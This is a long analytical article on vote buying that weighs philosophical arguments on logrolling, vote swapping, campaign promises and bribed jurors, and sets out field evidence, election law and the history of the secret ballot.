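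Lippert-Rasmussen's distinction between two rankings also separates logrolling from vote selling. Andy votes for Ben's project although he thinks it is a waste, so he looks like Seller voting for bows. But once they trade votes, the likely results are both projects or neither, and Andy prefers both. His vote still follows his ranking of what the group might do. Carl can complain that Andy ignored his interests, but not that Andy voted for a reason unrelated to the decision.

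### Citizens who swap votes

Almost every American state gives all its presidential electors to the candidate who wins the most votes there. In 2000 this was a problem for people who supported Ralph Nader of the Green Party but preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. A vote for Nader in a close state might help Bush, but the Green Party would qualify for federal funding only if Nader won more than 5 per cent of the national vote. A website called voteswap2000.com put Nader supporters in close states in touch with Gore supporters in states where the result was not in doubt, so that each could promise to vote for the other's candidate.

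The site matched 5,041 people, but the secret ballot means nobody knows how many kept their promises. Four days after it opened, California's Secretary of State, Bill Jones, told the owners that they were corrupting the voting process and threatened to prosecute them. They shut down the matching system at once.

In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Jones had violated the right to free speech. The judges distinguished swaps from vote buying, in which people trade votes for money or other private profit, because a swapper can gain only a slightly better chance of the election result she wants. The state's lawyers had more or less conceded that two people could lawfully swap votes without a website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site* found the court's analysis generally right.

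When the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Porter v. Jones* in 2008, Judge Kleinfeld dissented, joined by two colleagues. He thought that a vote swap is vote buying, since contract law has long treated a promise as something of value and California forbids people to offer "money or other valuable consideration" for a vote. Each person in a swap both buys and sells a vote, he wrote, whereas an ordinary vote sale has one buyer and one seller. He also feared that voters in a large, safe state could use swaps to flood smaller states with votes.

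A defender of vote markets can accept Kleinfeld's description of a swap as a sale and argue that, since there is nothing wrong with swaps, there is nothing wrong with some sales. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks people may never exchange votes for anything, but it doesn't show that they may sell them for cash. Suppose a Nader supporter in Florida points out that her vote could decide the presidency while her swap partner's vote in Massachusetts could not, and asks for $20 on top of the swap. Until then, everything she was to receive had to do with the election. If she goes ahead only because of the $20, she is voting for the same kind of reason as Seller.

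Joseph Bowen, a philosopher writing on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog (not the Bowen of the court case), compares a vote swap and a vote sale, both made in a pub. Ann and Ben support different parties, but both want to keep out a third. Each lives where the other's party has the better chance of beating it, so they agree to vote for each other's parties. Carl, whose own party is certain to win where he lives, buys Dana five pints to vote for it in her constituency, where the race is close. Bowen argues that the swap does not turn wealth into power or take advantage of anyone's need. He also thinks that Ann and Ben meet the republican ideal of citizenship by helping to shape how they are governed.

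A reader replied in the comments that swaps can be unequal too, since a voter in a close constituency could demand two safe votes for her own. That is true, but her advantage comes from where she lives, not from what she owns. It is also limited because each partner has only one vote to give her, whereas Carl could go on buying pints for strangers until he ran out of money.

### Candidates who promise benefits

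Freiman takes another comparison from Sandel, who asked how a candidate's promise of farm subsidies to Iowa corn growers differs from paying them for their votes. Sandel considered three possible differences and rejected them all. The subsidy would come from public funds, but that seems to make the promise worse, because taxpayers would pay for it. The candidate might break his promise, but farmers can allow for that by valuing a $1,000 subsidy with a 30 per cent chance of passing at $300. Cash goes to particular people rather than the public at large, but so does a corn subsidy.

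Sandel concluded that if the payments are wrong, the promises are wrong too. Freiman argues instead that because the law should not make it a crime to promise subsidies, it should not make it a crime to pay voters. He points out that few people object to a policy merely because it benefits students, homeowners or the elderly. He tells critics who would abolish political favours altogether that people in a state without them would have no incentive to buy votes for harmful ends. But some buyers want the office itself, and others want to impose a moral or religious cause on everyone else.

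In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), the US Supreme Court distinguished campaign promises from payments for votes. Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky in 1979, called the commissioners' salaries outrageous and promised to cut them if he won. Kentucky law forbade candidates to offer voters anything of value, and the state's courts had applied this to promises to serve for less pay. Brown withdrew the pledge and won, but his opponent sued and a state appeals court ruled against Brown. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that people may vote for their own benefit so long as they expect to get it through "the normal processes of government" and not through "some private arrangement". Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, noted that Brown had made his pledge in public, that the money would come from public funds, that other officials would have to approve the cut,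 and that all taxpayers would benefit, however they had voted.

Sandel's objections weaken some of these reasons. He had already argued that using public money does not make a promise more acceptable, and a promise to corn growers benefits far fewer people than Brown's did. The difference in openness is also partly a result of the law, because people buy votes in secret when the practice is illegal. The best reason is that Brown's supporters and opponents would all have benefited, and this is true of the corn subsidy as well. A farmer who votes against the candidate still gets the subsidy if he wins, so the promise gives her a reason to vote for him only because her vote might help him win. If she values the subsidy at $300 and has one chance in 10,000 of deciding the election, her expected gain from voting for him is three cents. If a buyer pays her $30 for her vote, she gains $30 whoever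 wins.

In *Vote Buying and Tax-Cut Promises*, the law professor Thom Brooks calls this difference illusory, since under a secret ballot a voter can take the cash and vote for someone else. But his point applies only to sellers who cheat. A seller who keeps her word votes as she does because of the money, and a buyer who expected every seller to cheat would not pay.

Brooks also describes vote buying that works much more like a promise. Some buyers give a voter half of a banknote, or one shoe, before the election, and the rest only if their candidate wins. If he wins, she gets the other shoe whether or not she voted for him, just as the farmer gets her subsidy, so the incentive is the same. Only the Supreme Court's distinction separates the two cases. No other official has to approve the delivery of a shoe, and voters who get no shoe have had no chance to argue against it. On Lippert-Rasmussen's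 view, too, the shoe is not part of what the electorate is deciding.

In *Vote Buying and Election Promises* (2011), Lippert-Rasmussen found it hard to see a substantial difference between the two practices. The paper's "essential distinction" is that a contract binds both sides, while a promise binds only the person who makes it. Lippert-Rasmussen also argued that people who reject vote buying because it produces inequality should, to be consistent, reject election promises that produce inequality. Brooks is not convinced that the distinction is clear. If you and I agree that I will pick you up tomorrow, he says, I am equally obliged to come whether we call the agreement a promise or a contract.

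His example shows that the driver has an obligation either way, but the difference is whether the passenger has one too. A farmer who hears a promise of subsidies owes the candidate nothing. She can listen to his opponent and change her mind on the way to the polls. A tenant who has taken $30 has promised her vote, so if she learns something that changes her mind, she has to break her word to vote differently.

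Brooks concludes that promises and payments can both wrongfully manipulate voters, but that only payments are easy to ban. Officials can trace money that goes to particular voters before an election, but they could hardly forbid candidates to say what they would do in office, because voters need to know. This is a good practical reason for treating the two differently. But if it were the only reason, a perfectly enforceable ban on selfish promises would be desirable, and few democrats would want one. Voters might not want one either, because in Dekel and colleagues' model, vote sellers get more when parties compete through promises than when they pay up front.

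### Jurors who take money

In Cato Unbound's *Markets with Just a Few Limits*, Somin argues that Brennan and Jaworski's defence of vote buying would also commit them to letting people pay jurors to reach the right verdict or to deliberate more carefully. He says voters and jurors both have a duty to promote the interests of strangers, who usually cannot escape the decision. A defendant cannot choose another jury, and people who voted against the winner still have to live under the winner. Somin thinks few other forbidden markets have both features.

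Sandel thinks votes are not for sale for the same reason that a citizen called for jury duty may not hire a substitute. One commenter on *Selling Votes* describes jury duty as a weak obligation to take part in a process that society owns in common.

The obvious answer for defenders is that a juror who takes a bribe breaks a duty she already had. She must decide on the evidence, so she may not acquit the accused as a favour to his brother. The bribe pays her for something she may not do for free, and the thesis does not imply that she may sell that.

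This answer is weaker if the evidence has already convinced her that the man is innocent. She may then vote to acquit him, but most people would still think it wrong for her to accept $500 from his brother to do so. Defenders can say that jurors also have a duty not to accept payment from either side. But if that counts as a prior duty, defenders could answer every counterexample by claiming a similar duty for any good that people may give away but not sell, which would make the thesis trivially true.

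A better answer is that jurors have a duty to be impartial. A payment is one of many things that would give a juror a stake in the verdict, and a court would also remove an unpaid juror who was the accused man's closest friend. This explains why the $500 is wrong without treating cash as a special case.

Unlike jurors, voters have no duty of impartiality, at least in law. A court would not let a farmer sit on a jury deciding whether to award him money, but he may vote for his own subsidy. The Supreme Court has said it never required people to vote "without taint of individual benefit". Jurors also usually swear to decide on the evidence, whereas voters may stay at home or vote without knowing anything about the candidates. So defenders of vote markets can condemn the bribed juror without condemning the vote seller.

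Jason Brennan can't use this answer as easily, because the standard he sets for voters is close to what a juror owes. He could still argue that a juror's oath gives the court and the accused a claim on her that voters give no one. But he would then have to accept that an unsworn juror could rightly take $500 for a verdict she had honestly reached. Somin's practical objection would also remain, because a court could not reliably distinguish her from a juror who had changed her mind for the money.

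Critics can also extend the trust argument to unpaid favours by arguing that voters have a duty not to use their power simply because an outsider wants them to. If the aunt put her nephew's inheritance into a fund merely to please the broker, she would wrong the boy even if she received nothing in return.

### Voting at someone else's direction

Mary took $100 from Natalie to vote a straight Democratic ticket. Given these comparisons, Brennan and Jaworski have to say whether Mary could permissibly have voted that way for free merely because Natalie told her to.

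If she could not, the thesis may be true, but it does not justify her sale or any other in which the seller votes for a candidate only because the buyer chose him. It would still allow someone to pay a citizen to turn out and vote as she thought best. It might also allow the tenant who had spent weeks deciding on the buyer's candidate to take $30 for voting for him, as long as the money played no part in her decision.

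If she could, critics have to explain what difference the money makes. They can point to scale. Natalie could direct only a few friends' votes by asking, but with $100,000 she could buy a thousand at the price she paid Mary. Scale is a good reason for a law against vote buying, because a law has to deal with the whole practice, but it is a weak reason to condemn Mary, who sold only one vote. Brennan and Jaworski could also answer the argument from scale by designing a market that kept purchases small.

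Critics therefore do better to say that what Mary did would have been wrong even for free. They then need not treat money as special, and they can explain why the other deals seem more acceptable. Andy, the vote swappers and the corn growers can all vote for the public result they prefer among those they can realistically get, whereas Seller votes for a result he does not prefer. But critics must also fault a man who votes as his wife asks, against his own opinion, to keep the peace at home. Many people who disapprove of Mary's deal would see nothing wrong with that.

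## What happens where votes are bought: the field evidence

Arguments about vote markets usually take for granted that many people would sell their votes and that the sellers would vote as they had promised. Researchers can check both assumptions in much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, where parties hand out cash, food and other gifts before elections.

### Who gets offers, and who accepts them

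People tend to hide their dealings with vote buyers, which are usually illegal and often shameful. Researchers try to get round this with a list experiment. They divide a sample at random into two groups. One group sees a list of, say, four harmless things that can happen in a campaign, such as receiving a leaflet, and each person says only how many happened to her. The other group does the same with a fifth item added, a party offering a gift for her vote. If the first group averages 2 and the second averages 2.24, about 24 per cent of the second group must have had an offer. The researchers learn this without anyone having to admit to one.

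*Vote Buying and Social Desirability Bias* (Gonzalez-Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues, 2012) used indirect questions to estimate that 24 per cent of registered voters in Nicaragua had been offered a gift or service for their vote in the 2008 municipal elections. Only 2 per cent reported an offer when asked directly, so a survey that relied on direct questions would have missed most of the vote buying.

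List experiments have weaknesses of their own. If each group has 500 people, whose answers typically differ by about one item, the estimate could easily be 12 percentage points too high or too low. People also misunderstand the task. *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, by Kao and Lust, found that respondents in a list experiment across three countries gave away their answers to individual items more than half the time. The list no longer hides the answers of someone who responds aloud item by item, and that person may leave out the gift.

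*Do gifts buy votes?* (Guardado and Wantchekon 2021) uses a survey of about 23,000 people in 17 African countries about national elections held between 2000 and 2005. Of these people, 18.3 per cent said that a candidate or party had offered them something, such as food or a gift, in return for their vote. The interviewers asked only about offers, because people find it less embarrassing to admit to an offer than to accepting one. People who often went without food, cooking fuel, medical care or water were more likely to have had an offer, as critics of vote markets would expect. But so were men, people with jobs and people with some schooling, perhaps because party workers meet them more often.

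Vicente (2007), in *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, asked whether people accepted offers for their votes in São Tomé and Príncipe, a poor island state off the West African coast that held parliamentary and presidential elections in 2006. Respondents who knew of offers to people close to them said that about 90 per cent of the offers had met with some acceptance. The median price of a vote was $7.10 in the parliamentary election and $4.20 in the presidential one, in a country with an average income of about $100 a month. For an American earning $4,000 a month, the same shares of income would be $284 and $168. Relative to income, these prices were several times as high as the Dodge County prices that Freiman thought too low to be irresistible.

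Few Americans receive such offers now, but many say they would take one. Just before the election of November 2016, Gans-Morse and Nichter (2021) put hypothetical offers to a nationally representative sample. Nearly 12 per cent said they would sell their vote for $25, and nearly 20 per cent for $100. People who attached little importance to living in a democracy were more willing. Using a list experiment, Bahamonde (2022), in *Still for Sale*, estimated that a quarter of American voters would sell, but for a minimum of $418, according to a summary by the Finnish research centre INVEST, *Are votes still for sale?*

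These answers are hypothetical, and the two studies report very different prices. Researchers have paid little attention to what voters would charge, according to *Selling their vote expensively* (2024), an article on information, apathy and age published in *Party Politics* in March 2026. Still, if 12 per cent of the voters in a county of 11,000 would sell for $25, a buyer could get 1,320 votes for $33,000. And since so many people in a rich country say they would sell, relieving poverty would probably not end the supply of votes for sale.

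Parties that cannot see how people vote have a reason to pay those who feel obliged to return a favour. Guardado and Wantchekon cite research by Frederico Finan and Laura Schechter in Paraguay, where politicians aimed their gifts at such people. A tenant who would feel bound by $30 is worth more to a buyer than one who would take it and vote as she liked. So the secret ballot protects conscientious sellers less than it protects unscrupulous ones.

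### Whether payment changes how people vote

Parties may pay people who already support them, so the fact that people voted for a party that paid them is weak evidence that the money changed their votes. To get variation that no party controlled, Vicente ran an experiment before São Tomé's presidential election in July 2006. His team worked with the electoral commission to campaign against vote buying in 40 areas, chosen at random from a sample of 50. They handed out 10,000 leaflets explaining that the practice was illegal, and told residents that accepting a gift mattered less than letting it decide their vote. They interviewed the same 1,034 people before and after the election.

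People in the 40 areas might have given interviewers answers that fit the campaign's message. Vicente's team therefore gave them the leaflet before asking the first round of questions about vote buying, which concerned the parliamentary election in March. Any wish to please would then affect both rounds of answers and largely cancel out when he compared them.

After the campaign, people in those areas reported that money had less influence on how their neighbours voted. Turnout fell by three to six percentage points, according to Green's brief on the study, *Is Vote Buying Effective?*, and nearly 4 per cent of the vote moved from the challenger, Patrice Trovoada, to the incumbent president. Vicente infers that vote buying had been bringing people to the polls and helping Trovoada, who entered the race late. Trovoada still lost the election by 38.8 per cent to 60.6.

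The inference holds only if the campaign worked mainly by weakening vote buying. A leaflet from an official body might have made some residents nervous about voting, or more inclined to support the sitting president. The evidence is also less solid than the randomised design suggests, because only ten areas had no campaign, and Vicente described the effect on official results as borderline statistically significant in his 2007 draft.

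If the effect is real, it needs explaining, because buyers could do little to enforce the deals. Vicente asked about methods of enforcement such as buying a voter's identity card, having her photograph her ballot, or giving her a completed ballot to cast and having her bring back a blank one. Only 14 per cent of respondents who knew of offers to people close to them mentioned any of these. Vicente thinks sellers mostly kept their bargains of their own accord, for example because they felt obliged. Others felt free, like the resident of São Tomé who praised vote buying and added, "Anyway, I can vote for whoever I want."

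A promise of future benefits, such as a job, can influence a voter without relying on her sense of obligation, because she gets the benefit only if her patron wins, like the second shoe in Brooks's example. Wantchekon (2003), in *Clientelism and Voting Behavior*, reports an experiment in Benin in which voters in randomly chosen places heard either a clientelist campaign message, promising favours, or one about public policy. The clientelist message worked best for incumbents and regional candidates and appealed less to women than to men. Vicente and Wantchekon (2009), in *Clientelism and Vote Buying*, compared the two experiments and suggested that incumbents gain more from clientelism and challengers more from cash.

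Evidence from other countries mostly suggests that vote buying is less effective there. Guardado and Wantchekon found that people who had received offers were more likely to vote in only six of the 17 African elections. They also found more support for a particular party only in Nigeria in 2003, in an election that many people there regarded as fraudulent. In most of the countries, between 70 and 80 per cent of people thought it unlikely that anyone powerful could find out how they had voted. Politicians in Benin said that they gave gifts to draw crowds to rallies or to show that they were serious candidates, and did not expect a vote in return for each gift.

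Two limitations make Guardado and Wantchekon's finding that gifts helped a party in only one election less striking. Because they measured party support at the time of the survey, they compared it only in the eight countries with recent elections. This left out three of the six countries where offers were associated with higher turnout. They also did not know which party had made each offer. If two parties each won support by paying different people, their gains would partly cancel out in the figures. They looked for signs of this, such as fewer people without a party preference, and found none.

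Their null result is not the only one, though. *Do electoral handouts affect voting behavior?* (2018), an earlier study of theirs, finds that handouts had little or no effect on turnout or vote shares in Benin's 2011 presidential election. A later article, also called *Do gifts buy votes?*, adds 20 Latin American elections to the 17 African ones and finds a link between gifts and turnout in only 11 of the 37. Democratic Audit's *Do election handouts actually 'buy' votes?* (2018) lists similar results from Mexico, Taiwan and Uganda.

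### Paying for turnout and paying for a choice

Parties would be wasting a great deal of money if gifts did nothing, so researchers may have been looking for the wrong effect. Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter (2014) distinguish four things that a party can buy, depending on whom the voter favours and whether she would vote without a payment. They call the third "vote buying", but it is listed in this table as "choice buying" because "vote buying" is also the general term for all four.

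| What the party buys | Whom it pays | What she does for the money | Change in the party's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | A supporter who would stay at home | Votes | 1 vote |
| Abstention | An opponent who would vote | Stays at home | 1 vote |
| Choice | An opponent who would vote | Switches sides | 2 votes |
| Turnout and choice ("double persuasion") | An opponent who would stay at home | Votes for the party | 1 vote |

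Getting a voter to switch sides is worth twice as much as getting one to turn out or stay home, because one side gains a vote and the other loses one. It is also the hardest to check, because observers can see who turns up at a polling station but the secret ballot hides whom they choose. Political scientists disagree about whether survey data from Argentina show parties paying for switched votes or for turnout. Susan Stokes argued that party workers know their neighbours well enough to make weakly committed voters keep their bargains. Simeon Nichter replied that parties mostly pay their own supporters to turn out, and that the Argentine data fit this explanation better.

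Kenneth Greene (2025), in *The Machine Works*, thinks confusion between these practices explains the null results. He gathered 49 estimates of the effect of vote buying on turnout from 13 studies. The 41 observational estimates average 1.5 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the experimental estimates average about 0.2. Party workers who knock on doors without offering gifts raise turnout by about six points. In all the observational studies that rely on surveys, however, the questions about gifts did not record what the party wanted in return.

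Suppose a party pays 60 people and every payment works. Twenty are supporters who would have stayed at home and now vote. Twenty are opponents who would have voted and now stay at home. The last 20 are opponents who would have voted anyway and now vote for the party. The party gains 80 votes on its rival, but turnout is unchanged at 40 of the 60, so a researcher who looked only at turnout would wrongly conclude that the payments had failed.

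Parties mix their methods. A strategy paper leaked before the 2017 election for governor of the State of Mexico advised the ruling party to mobilise voters in its strongholds, discourage voting in opposition areas and win over waverers. The party's offers included cash, food, medical help and legal services. To tell these methods apart, Greene recommends asking voters what they think a party expects for its gift, or finding out from party sources what it intended in each area. Using both approaches, he found that turnout buying in Mexico worked very well. His explanation is persuasive, but voters' beliefs about what a party expects may depend on what they were going to do anyway, and a party may mobilise places where it already expects a high turnout.

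Changing people's choices seems to be harder. In an earlier paper, *Campaign Effects and the Elusive Swing Voter in Modern Machine Politics* (2021), Greene argues that brokers, the local agents who hand out the gifts, choose recipients based on what they have known about them for years. The election campaign then changes many people's opinions without the brokers noticing, so money goes to the wrong people. Payment still works on recipients whose opinions the campaign doesn't change, but strong campaigns leave few of them.

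A party can also bring in new voters. *Voter Buying* (2016), by Daniel Hidalgo and Simeon Nichter, studies local politicians in Brazil who reward outsiders for registering in their town. Audits of the electoral roll made this harder, shrinking the electorate by 12 percentage points and cutting a mayor's chance of re-election by 18 points. Audits can remove names for other reasons, but the effects were larger in towns that had gained many voters from outside. This is some of the best evidence that paying people can decide who governs, and the buyers did not need to persuade anyone or break the secrecy of the ballot.

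A supporter who votes because her party gave her lunch is still voting for the candidate she prefers, so Lippert-Rasmussen's complaint does not apply to her. If parties mostly buy turnout, his objection does not apply to much real vote buying. The objection about wealth still does, because a rich party can use its money to bring out lukewarm supporters while a poor party's supporters stay at home. Paying opponents to abstain is closer to an ordinary vote sale, because an opponent who stays at home for $30 gives up her say for a reason unrelated to who should win.

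### What happens to government

The efficiency argument in Hasen's classification predicted that winners who had paid for office would try to recover the cost. Evidence from São Tomé fits the prediction that buyers pay more when office is worth more. Companies found oil off its coast in the late 1990s, and their 2003 bids for exploration rights came to 240 per cent of that year's national income. Vicente links the discovery to a sharp rise in vote buying and corruption, which residents had noticed. Votes for parliament also cost more than votes for president, and parliament had more power. But this is one country, and Vicente did not measure what the winners took once in office.

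The economist Stuti Khemani compared municipalities in the Philippines and found that where more households reported vote buying, local governments invested less in basic health services for mothers and children, and more children were severely underweight. A plausible explanation is that mayors who can win votes with gifts have less reason to fund clinics. But poor services could also encourage vote buying, since people with a bad clinic may be more willing to take what they can get before the election. The resident whom Vicente quotes said that vote buying was the only way to see anything good from politicians.

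Some voters believe that vote buying takes the place of public goods, and Baniya, Meserve and colleagues (2025), in *Vote Buying and Local Public Goods Provision*, found that these voters were more likely to prefer candidates who did not buy votes. Their experiment was not designed to show whether the belief causes the preference. In the African surveys, people who had been offered gifts thought no better of their local officials than others did, and if anything thought worse of them, so gifts do not seem to earn much gratitude after the election.

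Informing voters can even increase vote buying. Just before municipal elections in the Philippines, researchers told some voters about a large spending programme and how each candidate for mayor promised to use it. According to *Incumbent Advantage, Voter Information and Vote Buying* (2016), these voters knew more about the candidates' policies than others did, but they were also more likely to receive offers for their votes, and neither turnout nor vote shares changed. Perhaps the candidates were buying votes to offset the effect of the information. If so, educating voters might raise the price of votes without making politicians behave better, at least while candidates have money to spend.

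Vicente's results also suggest that vote buying in São Tomé raised turnout and helped a challenger against an incumbent with the advantages of office. But in *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*, a summary for the International Growth Centre, he writes that it would be going too far to encourage vote buying on these grounds. Closer competition improves government only if voters hold politicians to account for their policies, and he doubts that vote buying helps with that. If both candidates pay for votes, a close race could leave the winner with more debts and no clearer duty to the public.

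### Whether appeals to voters reduce it

Hicken, Leider and colleagues (2015) explain in *Measuring Vote-Selling* that campaigns against vote selling usually ask voters either to refuse the money or to take it and vote according to conscience. They compared the two requests in Sorsogon City in the Philippines. They invited some voters, chosen at random, to promise not to take any payment, and others to promise to vote their conscience even if they took one. A third group made no promise.

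In *Combating Vote-Selling*, Hicken and colleagues asked people to rate the candidates before the election and afterwards asked how they had voted, rather than asking whether they had sold their votes. If someone voted for a candidate other than her favourite, they treated the switch as a sign that she might have sold her vote. The measure is rough, because it counts a voter whom a good argument persuaded and misses one who took money to support the candidate she already preferred. It does, however, capture sellers who vote against their own view.

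The promise to refuse payment reduced switching, and the reduction was largest, at nearly 11 percentage points, in the race with the smallest payments. The promise to take the money and vote one's conscience was much less effective, probably because people overestimate their ability to resist the payment's influence. Someone who expects to feel no obligation takes the $10, finds that she does feel one, and votes accordingly.

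EGAP's *Effects of A Campaign Against Vote Buying in Uganda* describes a large campaign that a coalition of civil society organisations ran in the five weeks before the 2016 national elections. The experiment covered 918 parishes. Organisers visited villages, held meetings, delivered leaflets, put up posters and made recorded telephone calls. Christopher Blattman and his colleagues found that candidates offered gifts as often as before, but votes moved from well-funded incumbents, who did most of the buying, to their poorer challengers. Many voters apparently still accepted gifts but no longer felt they owed a vote in return.

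Turnout also rose, partly because challengers campaigned harder and bought more votes in places where incumbents had dominated, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The appeal weakened the incumbents' hold but also attracted new buyers. The number of gifts people receive is not enough to judge such a campaign, since people in Uganda kept receiving gifts but voted differently.

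The campaigns against vote buying helped the incumbent in São Tomé and hurt incumbents in Uganda, probably because different sides were relying on money. In São Tomé, the challenger had come late and used cash to catch up, whereas in Uganda the incumbents had more to spend. Critics who fear that money would entrench the powerful can cite Uganda, and defenders who hope that it would help outsiders can cite São Tomé. In both cases the buyers were politicians, and neither involved poor citizens using their own money to gain influence.

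### Why evidence from an illegal trade is limited

All this evidence comes from places where buyers could not enforce a bargain in court. Vote buying is illegal in more than 90 per cent of countries, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The effects of a legal market could be larger or smaller than those observed, depending on which claim is being tested.

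The weak effects found in the African surveys do little to support the case for vote markets. Gifts may fail to change votes because the secret ballot lets sellers cheat, and a legal market would have to prevent this for buyers to find it worth paying. Under either of Freiman's remedies, open voting by sellers or transfer of the ballot, buyers would get the votes they paid for, so payment could shift many more votes than it did in Benin. More people might also be willing to sell if selling were legal and open.

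Critics also cannot assume that a legal market would have the same effects on public services. The municipalities that Khemani studied had no caps on prices or spending, no public register of sales and no equal budgets. Their politicians also had other ways of misusing office, and a mayor who neglects clinics may do so whether or not he buys votes. Taylor's scheme is so unlike the handouts in the Philippines that comparing the two is of little use. A minimal market, in which the state merely stopped prosecuting buyers, would be much closer to those handouts.

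Some vote buyers also use threats. Gonzalez Ocantos, Kiewiet de Jonge and colleagues (2020) report in *Carrots and sticks* that parties in Guatemala prefer gifts to threats because they want voters to like them, but that their brokers sometimes intimidate voters. About 11 per cent of Vicente's respondents said that someone close to them had faced intimidation. If a seller fears the buyer, her acceptance is poor evidence that she values the money more than her vote. A legal market might drive such brokers out by giving voters a safer buyer, or it might let the same brokers operate legally.

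One practice in São Tomé did resemble a legal transfer. Some buyers paid the other side's supporters for their identity cards. The sellers could not vote without the cards, so the buyers did not have to trust them.

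## Bans on vote buying and the secret ballot

Most vote buyers have to trust the seller, unlike those who paid for identity cards in São Tomé. Suppose a buyer gives the tenant in Dodge County $30 to vote for his candidate at the polling station, and she votes for the other one. He cannot sue her, because courts do not enforce illegal agreements and he would be confessing to a crime. He will probably never find out, because she marked her ballot alone and dropped it into a box with thousands of others.

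The secret ballot lowers the price a buyer is willing to pay for a vote. If the money changes only one seller's vote in five, a buyer who pays $30 a head spends $150 for each vote he gains. If he thinks a changed vote is worth $60, he should offer no more than $12, and some people who would sell for $30 will turn him down.

A ban on vote buying and a secret ballot each address a problem that the other cannot. England had laws against electoral bribery long before it adopted the secret ballot in 1872, but while voting was public, a briber could check that the people he bribed had voted as agreed. If voting were secret but vote buying were legal, buyers could still pay for anything they could observe, such as an opposing voter staying at home, and could sue that voter for turning up to vote.

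Secrecy protects a tenant from her landlord only if it is compulsory, so that even voters who want to prove how they voted cannot. Freiman suggested that vote sellers might agree to give up their anonymity, but if the law let the tenant show her ballot, her landlord could ask to see it and, if she refused, assume she had voted against his wishes. Voters who had pleased their landlords would gladly show theirs, which would make those who refused look more suspicious. Mill would have objected to compulsory secrecy because he wanted voters to answer to the public.

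Voters also have to believe their ballots are secret. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* reports survey and laboratory evidence that offers of goods lower voters' trust in ballot secrecy. The offer itself may therefore help the buyer, since a seller who suspects the buyer can find out how she voted has more reason to keep her word.

### What the laws forbid

In the United States, 52 U.S.C. 10307(c), which Congress passed as part of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, makes it a crime to pay, offer or accept money "either for registration to vote or for voting". The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The law applies only when a federal office is on the ballot, but the payment need not concern that office. In 1999, a federal appeals court upheld convictions for vote buying in Dodge County because candidates for federal office appeared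 on the same ballot as the candidates for commissioner.

The older 18 U.S.C. 597 bans paying someone to vote, to withhold a vote, or to vote for or against a candidate (GPO 2010). The penalty is up to one year in prison, or two if the violation was willful. According to *Pay the Voter*, a student note in the California Law Review, courts have read the law narrowly and require prosecutors to show that the payment was meant to influence the election of a federal officer, so paying for votes for a county commissioner is not enough.

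Section 113 of Britain's *Representation of the People Act 1983* covers anyone who gives money or a job to induce a voter to vote or to refrain from voting. Lending, offering and promising count as giving. The section also covers a voter who receives a reward after the election, so it would still apply to Brooks's buyers who hand over the second shoe once their candidate has won. A separate offence called treating covers food, drink and entertainment given corruptly to influence a vote. Either offence could cover Carl's five pints for Dana's vote.

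The wording of these provisions covers different kinds of payment:

| Payment for | 52 U.S.C. 10307(c) | 18 U.S.C. 597 | British section 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for a particular candidate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turning out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staying at home | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Registering to vote | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

All three go further than most philosophical objections to vote selling. Paying a well-informed citizen to vote her conscience in a British general election is bribery, although Brennan thinks it might be a small public service, and neither the trust argument nor Lippert-Rasmussen's argument condemns it. A practical reason for a broad rule is that if the law allowed payment for turnout, a buyer could always claim that he had paid only for turnout and that the voter had chosen the candidate herself.

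The federal ban covers only federal elections, but it can reach schemes aimed at local ones. A developer named Smilowitz bribed people to vote unlawfully in the village of Bloomingburg, New York, and he and his co-defendants falsified records so that these people appeared to live there. He argued that the federal law did not apply because he cared only about a local election. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the appeals court upheld his conviction because the scheme had exposed future federal elections to corruption. People falsely registered for a village election would still have been on the roll when the village next voted for Congress.

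All three provisions also punish the seller. Many people would rather spare a tenant who needs the money, and sparing her could also deter buyers. If the law punished only the buyer, she could take his $30 and report him to the police, so he would have to trust her both to vote as agreed and not to report him. When both can go to prison, each has a reason to keep quiet.

Indian law allows up to a year in prison for giving or taking an electoral bribe, but the authorities put much of their effort into intercepting goods before they reach voters. In April 2024, before voting began in that year's general election, the Election Commission of India announced that officials had already seized cash, alcohol, drugs, precious metals and gifts worth about 46.5 billion rupees (roughly $560 million), more than during the whole 2019 election. The figure is a poor measure of vote buying, because drugs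 made up almost half of it and seizures rise when officials search harder.

The Indian authorities can also cancel an election. In 2019 they called off the parliamentary vote in Vellore, a constituency in Tamil Nadu, after officials found a large amount of cash that they believed was meant for voters. The vote was held in August instead. Cancelling a vote takes away what the buyer was paying for, but it also makes people who took no money wait months to vote, and a candidate who expected to lose might welcome the delay.

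### What happened when ballots became secret

Chile adopted a single official ballot in 1958. Until then, each party printed its own, and anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. Landowners registered their workers, taught them to sign their names because only literate people could vote, and went with them to the polls.

The workers whom landlords controlled most were the *inquilinos*, who lived permanently on the estates. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explain why these workers obeyed. Life on an estate was hard but better than the alternatives, so the threat of eviction was serious. If an inquilino's place was worth $200 a year more to him than his best alternative, his landlord could demand his vote for nothing, even if he would have refused to sell it to a stranger for $50. A party could therefore get votes more cheaply from one landlord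 than from a hundred independent farmers.

Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities. The right-wing parties' share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and by 30.3 points in those with more. They attribute the difference of about 14 points to the landowners' loss of control. In 1957 the right had done noticeably better where there were more inquilinos, but by 1965 this advantage had disappeared.

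The right might have lost ground on the estates during those eight years even with the old ballot papers, because the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters, formed a party in 1957 and won the presidency in 1964. Baland and Robinson partly allow for this by comparing inquilinos with other farm workers, who had voted differently from them before the reform and voted much like them after it. But the results are weaker when they let each province follow its own trend, and those for the 1961 election are less conclusive. They also had to make assumptions about how many inquilinos had registered to vote, because no records showed it.

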